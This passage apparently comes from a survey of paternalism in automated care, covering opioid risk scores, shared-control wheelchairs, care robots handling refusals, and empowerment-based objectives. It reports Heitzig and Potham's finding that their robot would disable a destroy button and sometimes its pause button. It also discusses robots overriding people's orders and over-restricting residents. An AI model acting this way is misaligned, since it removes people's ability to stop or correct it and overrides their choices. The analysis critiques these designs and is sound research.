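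The apparent reduction in deaths is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. The researchers added mortality as an exploratory outcome after the trial had started. The raw death rates were almost the same, at 6.7% before the switch and 6.9% after it, and the benefit appeared only after the researchers adjusted for time, medical centre and patient characteristics. A stepped-wedge trial has to adjust for time, but the result then depends on whether the adjustment is correct.

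The effect is also surprisingly large. Odds 22% lower would reduce a death rate of 6.7% to about 5.3%, but only an extra quarter of the patients received a review. If the reviews alone accounted for the benefit, they would have had to prevent about four in five of the deaths expected among those extra patients. The reviews may have gone to the patients in most danger, or the new "very high risk" label may have changed care without a review. The estimate may also be too high.

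In *Impact of Mandated Case Review Policy on Opioid Discontinuation and Mortality*, Li, Barr and colleagues (2023) analysed the 10,685 trial patients on long-term opioid treatment. Patients under the wider mandate were 11.2 percentage points less likely to stop opioids, and their mortality was 3.3 points lower. This is consistent with reviews keeping patients in care, but it cannot prove that continuing opioids kept them alive.

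The results were worse among patients newly diagnosed with opioid addiction during the trial, for whom the wider mandate was associated with 74% higher odds of death within 90 days (odds ratio 1.74, 1.06 to 2.87). The increase was greatest among those who had an opioid prescription before the diagnosis but none after it. This last comparison is unreliable because the patients' doctors, not random assignment, determined who lost the prescription. Darius Rastegar, a physician who commented on the analysis, suggested that rapid tapering and a shortage of support might explain the deaths.

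Every patient in the trial had a STORM score, and patients before and after the switch had nearly identical predicted risks. The trial varied the label and the required review, so it tested the action attached to a score rather than the score itself. It did not compare a review with a refusal, or test reviews for patients with low scores, who might also have benefited.

McElfresh and colleagues report that STORM predicts less well for veterans who are older, female or non-white, and that its developers had last updated it with data from 2014–2015. Several of the researchers worked for the Department of Veterans Affairs, so their favourable comparison of STORM with NarxCare is not neutral. Reviews also take a lot of staff time, and expanding them to the top 5% strained many medical centres.

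### Seeing and contesting a score

Patients generally have no say in whether a pharmacy reports their prescriptions, and they cannot look themselves up in NarxCare. According to Bamboo Health, they can ask the state for a copy of the prescription data and have errors corrected. A patient who thinks a doctor has wrongly refused her a drug can talk to the doctor, or contact the state's database administrator or medical board.

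Correcting the record helps if the database has mixed up two people with the same name, but not in the case of the man with 17 prescribers, whose record is accurate. He needs a chance to explain it, and he can't ask for one if nobody tells him that the score affected the decision. The Florida leaflet instructs providers to always discuss concerns with a patient before changing treatment, which would give him that chance if providers followed it.

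*Automated opioid risk scores* argues that opaque scores do patients an "epistemic injustice", meaning that they wrong patients as knowers. A patient knows how much pain she is in and why she changed pharmacies, but a doctor may trust a number more than her account. The paper also objects that outsiders cannot tell where the number comes from. Bamboo Health's manual lists the inputs and the rough weight of some of them, which partly addresses this objection, but a patient still cannot find out which inputs raised her own score.

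In 2019 the company advertised risk scores that could also use medical claims, ambulance records and criminal justice data, but it now states that NarxCare has never contained medical claims or criminal history. Both statements could be true if no customer ever used those additional sources, but a patient who cannot see her score has no way to check.

### The FDA's position

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that doctors can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. Wang and colleagues report that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not exempt software that gives a risk score for a disease or condition, and considers it a medical device. Yet NarxCare has reached doctors across the country without the FDA first reviewing its safety or accuracy.

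In 2023 the Center for U.S. Policy, a research and advocacy group, asked the FDA to take NarxCare off the market as an invalid and misbranded device. The FDA rejected the petition on procedural grounds, according to Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’*, so the rejection does not show that the agency considers NarxCare safe or exempt. Stricter enforcement seems unlikely soon because a presidential order of January 2025 told federal agencies to remove barriers to AI innovation.

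### The case for screening

Supporters of screening can point to the 108,000 fatal overdoses in the United States in 2022, of which 82,000 involved opioids. Zhou and colleagues cite these figures, along with research in which patients on at least 100 milligrams of morphine a day were up to nine times as likely to die of an overdose as those on less than 20. Medicare beneficiaries under 65 with disabilities make up 3% of the population but about a quarter of opioid-related hospitalizations and overdose deaths, according to Duke University's *Medicare Safety Policy Curbed High-Risk Opioid Prescribing, Long-Term Success Uncertain*. If a doctor could prevent even a few of these deaths, that would justify many needless conversations.

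Good predictions could also reduce overprotection. After the CDC issued prescribing guidelines in 2016, many doctors faced blanket limits on dose and supply. *Evaluating the validity and performance of a modifiable prediction model* argues that estimates of individual risk could support more nuanced decisions. A low-risk patient might then get adequate pain relief that a fixed limit would deny her.

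These are strong arguments for screening when the response does little harm. If 0.3% of flagged patients would otherwise die of an overdose, giving naloxone to 1,000 of them would reach about three who will need it, and may save them if someone is there to administer it. The other 997 would have a nasal spray they never use. Cutting the same patients' doses might not save those three and could leave hundreds in pain or withdrawal.

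## Wheelchairs and care robots that share control

To prevent collisions, care homes generally do not let older residents with cognitive impairment drive powered wheelchairs, according to *An intelligent powered wheelchair to enable mobility of cognitively impaired older adults*. Some homes ban the chairs for everyone, while others let residents drive if they pass a test.

The worry is reasonable because a powered chair and its driver can weigh well over 100 kilograms, enough to break a frail person's hip in a collision. A woman who walks to the toilet alone mainly risks injuring herself, but a driver may hit another resident who never agreed to the risk. Dignity of risk is a much weaker argument for letting someone endanger other people.

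But a ban also harms residents who are too weak to propel a manual chair, because they must wait for someone to push them. *Shared Control Policies for Safe Wheelchair Navigation of Elderly Adults* (Mitchell, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2014) cites an estimate that 60–80% of nursing home residents have dementia, and research linking reduced mobility to isolation, depression and dependence on carers. In *Wheelchair as a nexus*, an interview study of older stroke survivors in China, one nursing home resident felt safer in a manual chair than an electric one but disliked needing a caregiver every time.

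Software that slows, stops or steers a wheelchair near an obstacle can change whether a care home is justified in banning a resident from driving one. Suppose a resident driving without this help would injure someone once in 500 hours, an injury does 1,000 units of harm, and an hour of independent movement is worth 1 unit to her. Each hour of driving then causes an expected 2 units of harm for 1 unit of benefit, so the home is right to refuse. If the software prevents three quarters of the injuries, the expected harm falls to 0.5 units an hour and refusing becomes overprotection. A home that counted only collisions would still keep the ban, because it would prevent the remaining collisions too.

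Small trials suggest that such software can help people who otherwise could not drive a powered chair to do so. In 2008, Zeng and colleagues tested a chair that follows a chosen route but lets the driver steer away from it. Their five participants, aged 16 to 48, had cerebral palsy or a brain injury. All five could operate the chair, although none could drive a powered chair independently before the trial.

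The evidence from care homes is more mixed. Mitchell and colleagues describe a test of NOAH, a wheelchair that stopped when its camera detected something ahead. Six residents aged 66 to 97, who were not allowed powered chairs, drove it through a maze of foam walls in a care home basement. All six had fewer frontal collisions with the system on. But the chair stopped so readily that it frustrated them, and it slowed down those who were already good at avoiding obstacles. The camera also missed some collisions because its view was narrow.

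An infrared prototype described in *An intelligent powered wheelchair to enable mobility of cognitively impaired older adults* stopped the chair in 95% of trials with an object. At that rate, a resident who headed for an obstacle 20 times a day would hit one about once a day. Most bumps at walking pace or slower do little damage, but a care home would want to know how often the obstacle was a person.

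### How shared control works

Shared control combines a person's command with a machine's command to decide what a device does. The simplest version is a weighted average:

$$\text{command} = (1 - a) \times \text{user's command} + a \times \text{machine's command}$$

The weight a runs from 0, where only the user drives, to 1, where only the software does. Suppose the user pushes the joystick straight ahead, and the software calculates that the chair should turn 20 degrees left to clear a door frame. The chair turns 5 degrees left if a is 0.25 and 15 degrees left if a is 0.75.

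As a approaches 1, her joystick has less effect. If she moves it 10 degrees to the right, the chair's direction changes by 7.5 degrees when a is 0.25, by 1 degree when a is 0.9, and not at all when a is 1. If the software avoids obstacles better than she does, a designer who chooses a only to minimize collisions will keep it at 1.

Averaging a wheelchair user's steering commands with the software's can turn two safe commands into a dangerous one. If the user steers 30 degrees left to get around someone in the corridor and the software steers 30 degrees right, an equal blend sends the chair straight at the person. A designer therefore has to check the combined command as well as the two original ones, or briefly give the user or the software full control.

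Urdiales and colleagues built a system that adjusts the weight according to how safely, smoothly and directly the person and the machine have each been driving. In a 2011 test with 30 hospital patients who had moderate to severe cognitive impairment, it made the patients' driving performance more equal. A resident would get more help when she drives badly and regain control as she improves. But directness is a good measure only if she wants to take the shortest route. If she makes a detour past a friend's door, the system could score it as poor driving and reduce her control.

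### Stopping, steering or driving automatically

Viswanathan led a study of which kind of help residents prefer. Ten people from three care homes in the Vancouver area took part, aged 62 to 98 and all with mild to moderate cognitive impairment. Three already drove powered chairs, and five of the others had previously asked for one or been considered for one without getting permission. They tried three modes:

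- **Stopping:** the chair slowed within 60 centimetres of an obstacle and stopped within 30. The driver could then move away from the obstacle but not towards it, unless she was parking.
- **Steering correction:** the chair turned away from an obstacle within 30 centimetres, usually without slowing down.
- **Automatic driving:** the chair drove the whole route, and the user could only stop it.

In terms of the formula, stopping lets the machine block forward movement. Steering correction raises a to 1 for a few seconds, but only for direction. Automatic driving keeps a at 1 for the whole trip, except that the user can stop the machine.

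A researcher with a games controller played the part of the machine, following the chair and taking over when the mode required it. This let the team test the modes before anyone had built a chair that could perform them. The researchers explained this before each session, but several participants talked as if the chair were acting by itself.

Each participant spent five sessions on tasks such as entering an elevator, parking under a table and driving down a hallway. They tried every mode three times per task, then ranked the modes, which gave 50 rankings for each pair:

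| Comparison | Preferred the former | Preferred the latter | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering correction or stopping | 28 | 9 | 13 |
| Steering correction or automatic driving | 26 | 17 | 7 |
| Automatic driving or stopping | 26 | 18 | 6 |

The preference for steering correction over each of the other modes was statistically significant, but all 50 rankings came from ten people, so a few with strong views could have had a large effect. One reason for the result is that stopping prevents a collision but doesn't help the driver get past the obstacle. A man with Parkinson's disease complained that stopping left him to find a way round by trial and error. *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* (How, Wang and Mihailidis, 2013) evaluates a system that deals with this problem by adding spoken directions.

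Preferences also varied with the task and the day. Automatic driving did best in the hallway, the most routine trip. It did worst at parking under a table, where some participants shouted at the chair to stop or waved their hands. The man with Parkinson's disease wanted automatic driving when his symptoms made movement difficult, but otherwise wanted to drive himself. A woman who often fell asleep in automatic mode worried that she would forget how to drive. Another woman preferred automatic driving after her first session but chose modes that gave her more control as she became more confident. If staff had fixed her settings on the first day, she would have kept more protection than she came to want.

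The study could not show how well a real chair would prevent collisions, because a person with a good view of the room was preventing them. It also had no trials without assistance, which the researchers considered too dangerous for people who had already failed to get permission to drive. It is weaker evidence on safety than the foam maze study, but better evidence on what people want.

One woman wanted the chair to go where she told it to, even if that was a mistake, as long as it hurt nobody. A designer could follow this principle by making the chair stop more readily for people than for furniture. The man with Parkinson's disease similarly suggested that a chair should hit a box if that is the only way to avoid a person. A plain count of collisions gives hitting a box and hitting a person equal weight. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a formula for risk that matches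 human intuition.

Some designers assume that the more impaired a person is, the more the machine should drive. The chair in *Wheelchair Navigation System for Disabled and Elderly People* navigates autonomously for anyone with a severe cognitive impairment, but to avoid injuries, someone who did not need a wheelchair tested it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an autonomous chair can confuse or agitate people with cognitive impairment. In the NOAH trial, the more anxious or confused participants wanted more direct control. But neither study in care homes can show what suits people with severe impairment. For someone who cannot use a joystick, an autonomous chair may be the only way to move without a carer.

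### When a robot should accept a refusal

Designers face a similar problem when a person refuses medication. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson developed EthEl, a system that determines when to remind a patient to take medication and when a refusal is serious enough to notify a supervisor. They explain in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* that its rule came from a medical dilemma in which a competent adult refuses a recommended treatment and the doctor must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind.

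They score each option from −2, a strong violation of a duty, to +2, a strong fulfilment of it. In one example, a man refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. He understands the consequences, and the complications he risks are unlikely to be severe:

| Option | Respect for autonomy | Preventing harm | Doing good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Try again | −1 | +1 | +1 |

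Adding up the scores would favor trying again, 1 to 0. But Anderson and Anderson report that medical ethicists would accept the refusal, so adding up cannot be the right rule. They took answers to similar cases from work by Buchanan and Brock and trained a learning program on four of the 18 possible combinations of scores. The resulting rule also gave the accepted answer in the other 14. Under this rule, the doctor challenges a refusal only if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit.

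EthEl counts notifying a supervisor as trying again. Suppose a feverish man refuses his evening antibiotic because he wrongly thinks he has already taken it. The system notifies a nurse because he is confused and missing the dose could harm him. If he refused a vitamin tablet for the same reason and lost only a small benefit, the system would accept his refusal. It would also accept his refusal of the antibiotic if he understood the danger and did not want the drug, even if the illness could kill him.

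The rule therefore protects a competent person's refusal more firmly than any weighing of harms could. But it does so only if the refusal is fully autonomous, which a robot is badly placed to judge. A camera can detect that a tablet is still in its cup, but not whether the man left it there because he was confused or because he had decided not to take it. If the system wrongly classes him as confused, the rule allows it to override him to prevent even slight harm. That is acceptable when a nurse only comes to talk to him, but would be much more worrying if she came to make him swallow the tablet.

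A milder response can reduce the damage from such errors. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) simulates the Andersons' medication dilemma and includes a follow-up reminder that leaves the resident free to choose. In a 2017 example, the Andersons scored respect for autonomy at 0 for a reminder, −1 for a warning and −2 for notifying someone. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes a later version that ran in simulation and on a real robot.

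It is harder to decide what a care robot should do when a patient requests something than when he refuses it. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), the Andersons discuss a patient who asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine. They argue that if his doctor has told the robot to contact her when he starts to drink heavily, it should do so and not pour the wine. Treating requests differently from refusals is defensible, since a right to refuse treatment does not include a right to make others help with something harmful. But a man who can't reach the bottle needs the robot to carry out a choice that other adults can carry out themselves. Unless he agreed to the doctor's instruction, the robot restricts him in his own home.

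*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties* argues that a care robot may eventually need only one duty instead of several separate ones. That duty is to "satisfice expected welfare", which means to bring about a good enough expected outcome for people's welfare. This is simpler, but it protects a person's refusal only if the measure of welfare counts the harm of overriding it. If a designer measured welfare by doses taken, the robot would be another system that minimizes a single risk.

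Designers can also write the rules and their exceptions by hand. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes nine rules for an assistive robot. If a patient has physical problems during an exercise session, the robot pauses the session and alerts a nurse, who checks whether it can continue. Pausing restricts the patient less than cancelling if the nurse comes soon.

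### Matching help to need

A robot can also take over from someone who has refused nothing. Wilson and Tickle-Degnen, in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* (2018), propose a score for how well a robot's help preserves a person's autonomy:

$$\text{autonomy} = \frac{c - |\text{need} - \text{assistance}|}{c}$$

Need and assistance use the same scale, and c is the largest possible gap between them. Wilson and Tickle-Degnen measure assistance with nine levels from an occupational therapy manual, from verbal support at level 1 to complete assistance at level 9. If need uses the same levels, c is 8.

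In their example, a person sorting a week's medication puts a pill in the wrong place. After this first mistake, the robot might estimate her need at 2 and give level 2 help by saying that there is a mistake somewhere. The gap between need and help is zero, so the score is 1. If she hesitates and looks at the robot, it might raise its estimate to 3 and suggest where to move the pill. If it instead sorted everything for her, at level 9, the gap would be 6 and the score would drop to (8 − 6)/8, or 0.25.

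The score is also 0.25 if she needs level 9 help and gets only level 3. Wilson (2022), in *Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots*, explains that too much help can make people feel controlled, while too little can leave them unable to finish a task on their own. Counting both errors is better than only trying to prevent mistakes, because a robot with that single goal would do everything itself. But the two errors may not be equally bad, even though they get the same score.

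The harm from too little or too much help depends on the task. If the robot gives too little help with a shirt button, the person loses a minute and the robot can offer more, but with a blood thinner she may take a double dose. Too much help does more lasting harm during rehabilitation, when she needs the practice.

These differences matter most when the robot is unsure. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that she needs level 2 help and a 40% chance that she needs level 5. If too little help is as bad as too much, level 2 is the better choice, because its expected gap is 1.2 levels (40% of 3), compared with 1.8 for level 5 (60% of 3). If too little help is three times as bad, the weighted gap for level 2 rises to 3.6 and level 5 becomes the better choice. As with the decision threshold, someone has to choose the weights, and there is a strong case for asking the person who receives the help.

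The formula that Wilson and Tickle-Degnen print for choosing an action minimizes need minus assistance, without the absolute value that appears in the autonomy score. A robot that followed it literally would always give the most help available, because that makes the result as negative as possible. They clearly meant to minimize the size of the gap between need and assistance, but a small error like this in an objective can easily turn support into overprotection.

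A larger problem is that the autonomy score ignores whether a person wants the help he needs. If a man needs complete help with dressing and a robot dresses him against his will, he still scores a perfect 1 because the assistance matches his need. Wilson's later paper defines autonomy more broadly, as independence, choice, control and identity, but acknowledges that designers still lack measures of whether they have supported it. It cites a project in which designers, some of them visually impaired, worked on a robot to guide visually impaired people. They rejected having the robot approach anyone who seemed to need guidance, because they wanted to decide for themselves when to ask.

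### What residents and others want from care robots

In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) asked 23 people about a planned robot that would remind nursing home residents of therapy appointments and take them there. Five were residents, eight were caregivers, five were therapists, three were relatives and two were bystanders.

All the groups agreed that a resident's refusal should take priority over the benefits of therapy. But every group except the residents wanted the robot to encourage her before accepting the refusal. "It should motivate but not decide," one relative said. Therapists already try to persuade residents at least twice, but they also judge from experience when another attempt is pointless. One therapist doubted a robot could make that judgment.

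Encouragement can turn into pressure if a robot keeps repeating it. Suppose each reminder to attend therapy has a 10% chance of making a reluctant resident give in. Two reminders would get 19% of these residents to attend, and ten would get 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the home judged the robot by attendance, ten reminders would look much better than two, even though the residents would be no keener to go. A limit on reminders would prevent this, and residents could help set it.

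The groups disagreed more about the way back to residents' rooms. Some residents wanted to return alone, one of them to avoid burdening the robot. Caregivers worried that some residents could not judge the danger, and one said safety came first in such cases. Zhong and Schmiedel urge designers to look for ways to preserve both independence and safety. For example, the robot could follow at a distance, though a resident who wants to be alone may dislike that too.

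People may want more control when the stakes are higher, but many safety systems give them less. For *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 21 people aged 18 to 34 about household robots. For low-risk tasks such as watering plants, most preferred a robot that acted autonomously, whether or not they had taught it themselves. For fetching medication after surgery or preparing a snack for a child with allergies, they overwhelmingly preferred to control the robot directly, and ranked the fully autonomous one last.

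People's sense of control also depended on who had programmed the robot. On a five-point scale, the researchers' model predicted a control rating of 3.4 for a robot that the user operated, 2.5 for an autonomous robot that the user had taught, and 1.5 for one that the manufacturer had programmed. A robot can therefore act by itself without taking away all sense of control. But the participants were young, recruited through a university, and judging written descriptions. None took part as a care recipient, and someone with a tremor might feel more in control when a robot follows a routine she has taught it than when she operates it directly.

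Yang and colleagues draw on a criticism by Ghosh, Liedo and the roboticist Laurel Riek in *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics* (2024). It concerns "robot-mediated paternalism", in which a robot acts for a user's supposed benefit when she may not know or share its aim. Ableism, or prejudice against disabled people, can enter a design when engineers assume that a disabled person would want whatever makes her safer or faster. An example would be a wheelchair that always takes the shortest route when its user likes to wander.

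*Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile. The caregivers were generally positive about care robots, especially for logistics and heavy physical work, and some expected robots to give patients more autonomy. Only patients could confirm that expectation, so a larger sample does not help if it leaves them out.

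The four participants in *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) were closer to the intended users. All were in their 70s or 80s, and they described everyday difficulties with finding things, remembering medication and carrying heavy objects. They then watched videos of a cabinet with motorized drawers and a cart that moves by itself. They often said the robot should ask for their confirmation before closing a drawer or moving, so that it would not startle or hurt them. But all four wanted the cart to come automatically when their hands were full.

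Four people's reactions to videos cannot show how often someone would tolerate such questions at home. If a cabinet asked before closing every drawer, its owner might soon answer yes without listening, as nurses stop responding to frequent alarms. The cabinet could close drawers slowly without asking and ask only about the cart, which could knock her over. If dementia later made the questions confusing, the cabinet would still need to treat her pushing back on a drawer as a refusal.

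## A robot objective based on what a person can still do

Engineers who want a system to do more than minimize risk often turn the risk into a limit. The system maximizes the person's benefit as long as the probability of harm stays at or below a cap, d:

$$\text{maximize benefit} \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{harm}) \le d$$

This lets a robot leave someone alone if she is already safe enough, but the robot also needs a measure of benefit. Some researchers propose measuring what the person can still do, so that the robot doesn't have to know what she wants.

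### How a cap sets the price of restriction

For the 82-year-old woman on the hospital ward, the daily chance of a fall causing injury was 0.4% if she walked freely and 0.3% if staff confined her. A system that caps this risk at 0.4% lets her walk every day. If the cap is an average of 0.35%, the system confines her every other day, and if the cap is 0.3%, it confines her every day.

Preventing one injurious fall takes 1,000 days of confinement on average. A manager who sets the cap at 0.35% therefore treats such a fall as at least as bad as 1,000 days of confinement, perhaps without realizing it. That is ten times the weight given to a fall in the original example.

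The amount of confinement imposed for each fall prevented rises steeply as the cap d approaches zero. Suppose a belt lowers her risk from 0.3% to 0.29%, and a day in it is as bad as 11 days of ordinary confinement. A cap of 0.29% then imposes the equivalent of 100,000 days of confinement for each further fall it prevents. With a cap of zero, any amount of confinement is acceptable if it lowers the risk. If no restriction can bring her risk down to the cap, the problem has no solution, and a system that defaults to the safest option will use the belt.

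A cap can also protect too little. Unless its measure of benefit also includes avoiding injuries, a system with a cap of 0.5% has no reason to ask a nurse to offer her an arm, even though that would barely limit what she can do.

### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much a person's available actions can affect what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as the largest amount of information that actions can carry about later states of the world:

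$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

Here s is the present situation, A is the person's action and S′ is the later state. I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much an observer learns about the later state from knowing the action. The maximum is taken over every way she could choose among her actions, so it depends on what she could do, not on what she usually does.

If chance plays no part, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes a person can bring about. A resident who can reach 8 places has 3 bits. One who can reach only her bed and a chair has 1 bit, and one who cannot leave her bed has none. Each doubling adds one bit, so going from 2 places to 4 increases empowerment as much as going from 8 to 16.

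Unreliable help lowers empowerment. If a resident can ask for the garden or the day room, but staff take her to the wrong one a tenth of the time, she has 0.53 bits of empowerment instead of 1. If staff decide where to take her by tossing a coin, she has 0 bits, although she may see both places as often as before. A resident whom staff wheel through eight rooms on a fixed timetable also has 0 bits. A log of the places residents visit would not show this loss of control.

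### Assistants that increase empowerment

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) tested whether an assistant could help by increasing a person's empowerment without knowing her goal. They began with a simulated person trapped on a grid by blocks that were too heavy for her to move but that the assistant could move.

With four blocks around the person in the middle of the grid, the empowerment assistant helped the person reach the goal in all 100 trials, in an average of 4.8 steps. An assistant that inferred the goal from the person's movements also succeeded every time, in an average of 2.6 steps, when it had two candidate goals and one was right. But its success rate fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from its list, and to 50% when every square was a candidate. It sometimes put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further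 clue.

In the second experiment, 20 people tried to land a simulated spacecraft while software shared the controls without knowing the landing site. Each played 50 rounds with an ordinary copilot and 50 with one trained to favour states from which the craft could reach widely different positions. This training used a rough substitute for empowerment because empowerment itself took too long to calculate. The success rate was 17% with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the specially trained one. Participants also rated their control higher with the specially trained copilot (4.7 out of 7, against 3.6), but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions.

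When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, because a craft can go almost anywhere until it lands. A care robot with the same fault might stop a resident from acting on any of her options in order to keep them all open.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming assistant trained to write only the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer had a real choice to make. In a test with 18 people, 78% said they would enjoy using it more than a standard assistant. It made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, against 333), and people accepted a larger share of them (8.1%, against 6.2%). Similarly, a robot that helps people dress could hold out a sleeve but let them choose the cardigan. In rehabilitation, though, the predictable movements may be the ones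 a person needs to practise.

Ji, Lin and colleagues (*Scaling Empowered Agents*, 2026) have since made it practical to maximize empowerment in larger simulated worlds. Each agent increases its own empowerment, and one learned to build a house in the survival game Crafter. This work does not show how to help a person, and a care robot that gathered resources for itself could easily get in the person's way.

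### Counting the goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure power by the goals a person could attain. A goal is any condition of the world that she might want, such as being in the garden. For each possible goal, the robot estimates the probability that she would attain it if she tried, given a model of how people behave and what the robot itself will do. Attaining it later counts for less. The robot never guesses which goal she actually has. Her individual power, W, combines these discounted probabilities, C:

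$$W = \log_2 \sum_{\text{goals}} C^{\zeta}$$

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which rewards reliability, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. A resident who can reach either of two rooms for certain has 1 bit. A resident with a 50% chance of reaching whichever of four rooms she chooses has 0 bits, because 4 × 0.5² = 1 and log₂ 1 = 0.

The robot then combines the power of everyone affected:

$$\text{group power} = -\log_2 \sum_{\text{people}} 2^{-\xi W}$$

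This gives the most weight to whoever has the least power, and more so as ξ rises. Suppose ξ is 1 and each person has 1 bit of power, which is a choice between two options. No gain to one other person can make up for taking away someone's last choice, but large gains to two others could. On a 30-bed ward where each patient starts with 1 bit, a designer would need to set ξ to about 5 to make sure that gains to the other 29 could never justify taking one patient's last choice.

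The robot also adds up group power over time, giving less weight to later periods. The formula penalizes uncertainty. It also penalizes periods of very low power, so plenty of freedom next year does not fully compensate for none today. The robot usually picks actions with high long-term scores, but not always the highest. Heitzig and Potham avoid full maximization because their measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and fully maximizing it could push those aspects to a very bad level, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

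### Menus, confirmation and commitments

A robot that maximized plain empowerment would offer as many options as it could. Heitzig and Potham's robot would offer fewer to someone who makes mistakes, because a long menu lowers her chance of getting what she wants. They derive an ideal number of options of about

$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

where β describes how reliably she chooses. If β and ζ are both 2, the robot offers about six. That may still be too many, because she would pick the option she wanted only 60% of the time, compared with 79% if she had three. Raising ζ to 3 would shorten the menu to three.

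The robot would also sometimes ask for confirmation. If a person gives or confirms the wrong command 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%, acting on her first command gives a discounted success rate of 89%. Asking once raises it to 96%. Asking a second time lowers it slightly, because the extra delay outweighs the benefit of catching more errors.

Binding commitments help because a person can plan better if she knows what the robot will do. For example, a resident may be more willing to walk to the garden if the robot has committed to bringing her back whenever she asks.

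The result for off switches is less attractive. In most cases the robot would let a person pause it but would disable a button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently end its help. In one numerical example, it also disables the pause button once it expects the person to press it more than about one time in eleven. The person most bothered by the robot could therefore lose the ability to stop it. Nearly all the adults in Berridge and colleagues' survey considered a pause option very or extremely important.

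Heitzig and Potham prove that their axioms lead to formulas of this general form, but they chose one part of the form for simplicity and left most of the weights unspecified. They also prove their results on menus, confirmation, commitments and buttons, though some of these proofs rely on approximations and all concern toy models with one person. The result on commitments assumes that this person is perfectly rational.

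They calculated the button example numerically but ran no trials with people. An earlier version of the objective, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), guided a robot in a small simulated grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a simulated person's way without knowing where that person wanted to go. The human trials by Du, Ellis and their colleagues used simpler measures and did not involve care.

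### When to override an order

A robot that always follows orders cannot improve on them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) formalizes this point. In its model, a person gives an order at each step and the robot decides whether to follow it. Both want the best outcome by the person's values, but only she knows those values, and she sometimes makes mistakes.

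If a person has always wanted one dose of a blood thinner each evening, a robot could reasonably question her order for a second dose. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that learns her values from her orders as well as possible never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and does better if she makes mistakes.

The proof assumes that the robot's model of the person is right. Suppose a robot's model covers only fall risk and time, and leaves out privacy. A woman who wants privacy orders the robot to leave the bathroom, which would raise her risk of falling and save no time. No weighting of those two concerns could make the order sensible, so the robot treats it as a mistake and stays.

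In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models left out something the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features as well as the right ones obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. A designer unsure whether residents care about privacy should therefore include it in the robot's model.

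A robot can also check for gaps in its model. Milli and colleagues had a robot obey its first ten orders. It estimated the person's values from each order separately, then checked whether those values would have led it to the action the person ordered. With a complete model, the two actions would nearly always match, so frequent mismatches were a reason to keep obeying. In the simulations, this check improved the performance of robots with incomplete models without worsening that of robots with complete ones. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now.

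Even a perfect model would not settle whether a robot may override someone. The mathematics measures only how good the outcome is by that person's values, but in England and Wales an adult with capacity is legally allowed to make an unwise decision.

### Safety for the walking patient

An objective based on power still rewards safety, because a serious fall can destroy many later options. For one person, with the remaining weights set to 1, Heitzig and Potham's objective gives each day a penalty of 1/2^b, where b is the person's power in bits. If the woman on the ward has 3 bits when free and 1 bit when confined, her daily penalty is 0.125 when free and 0.5 when confined. If a fall left her bedridden with no choices, it would be 1.

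Confining her therefore adds 0.375 to the day's penalty, and a fall that leaves her bedridden adds 0.875 to each day that follows. Since confinement lowers her risk of an injurious fall by only 0.1 percentage points, it is worthwhile only if such a fall would leave her bedridden for more than about 430 days. Most injuries heal sooner or leave her some choices, so the robot would let her walk. It would confine her if any injurious fall were likely to disable her permanently and the robot gave enough weight to the future.

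That weight depends on the discount rate, which few nurses or patients would see. If each day counts 1% less than the one before, the whole future counts as about 100 days, and no injury could justify confinement. At 0.1%, it counts as 1,000 days, so a permanently disabling fall could justify it. Like the cap, the discount rate affects how heavily restriction counts.

Heitzig and Potham also expect, without formal analysis, that their robot would give a person the means to harm herself only if it believed she most probably would not do so. On a psychiatric ward, a patient's access to her own belongings could then depend on the robot's prediction of whether she would use them to harm herself.

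### Having options and living well

Having many options is different from having a good life. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that can either help a person attain any of four goals or give her a board of seven switches that affect none of them. Over three steps, the switches give her 9 bits of empowerment, while help with the goals gives her 3.7. A robot that maximized empowerment would therefore choose the switches. This is like giving a lamp with many colours to a resident who wants to visit her sister.

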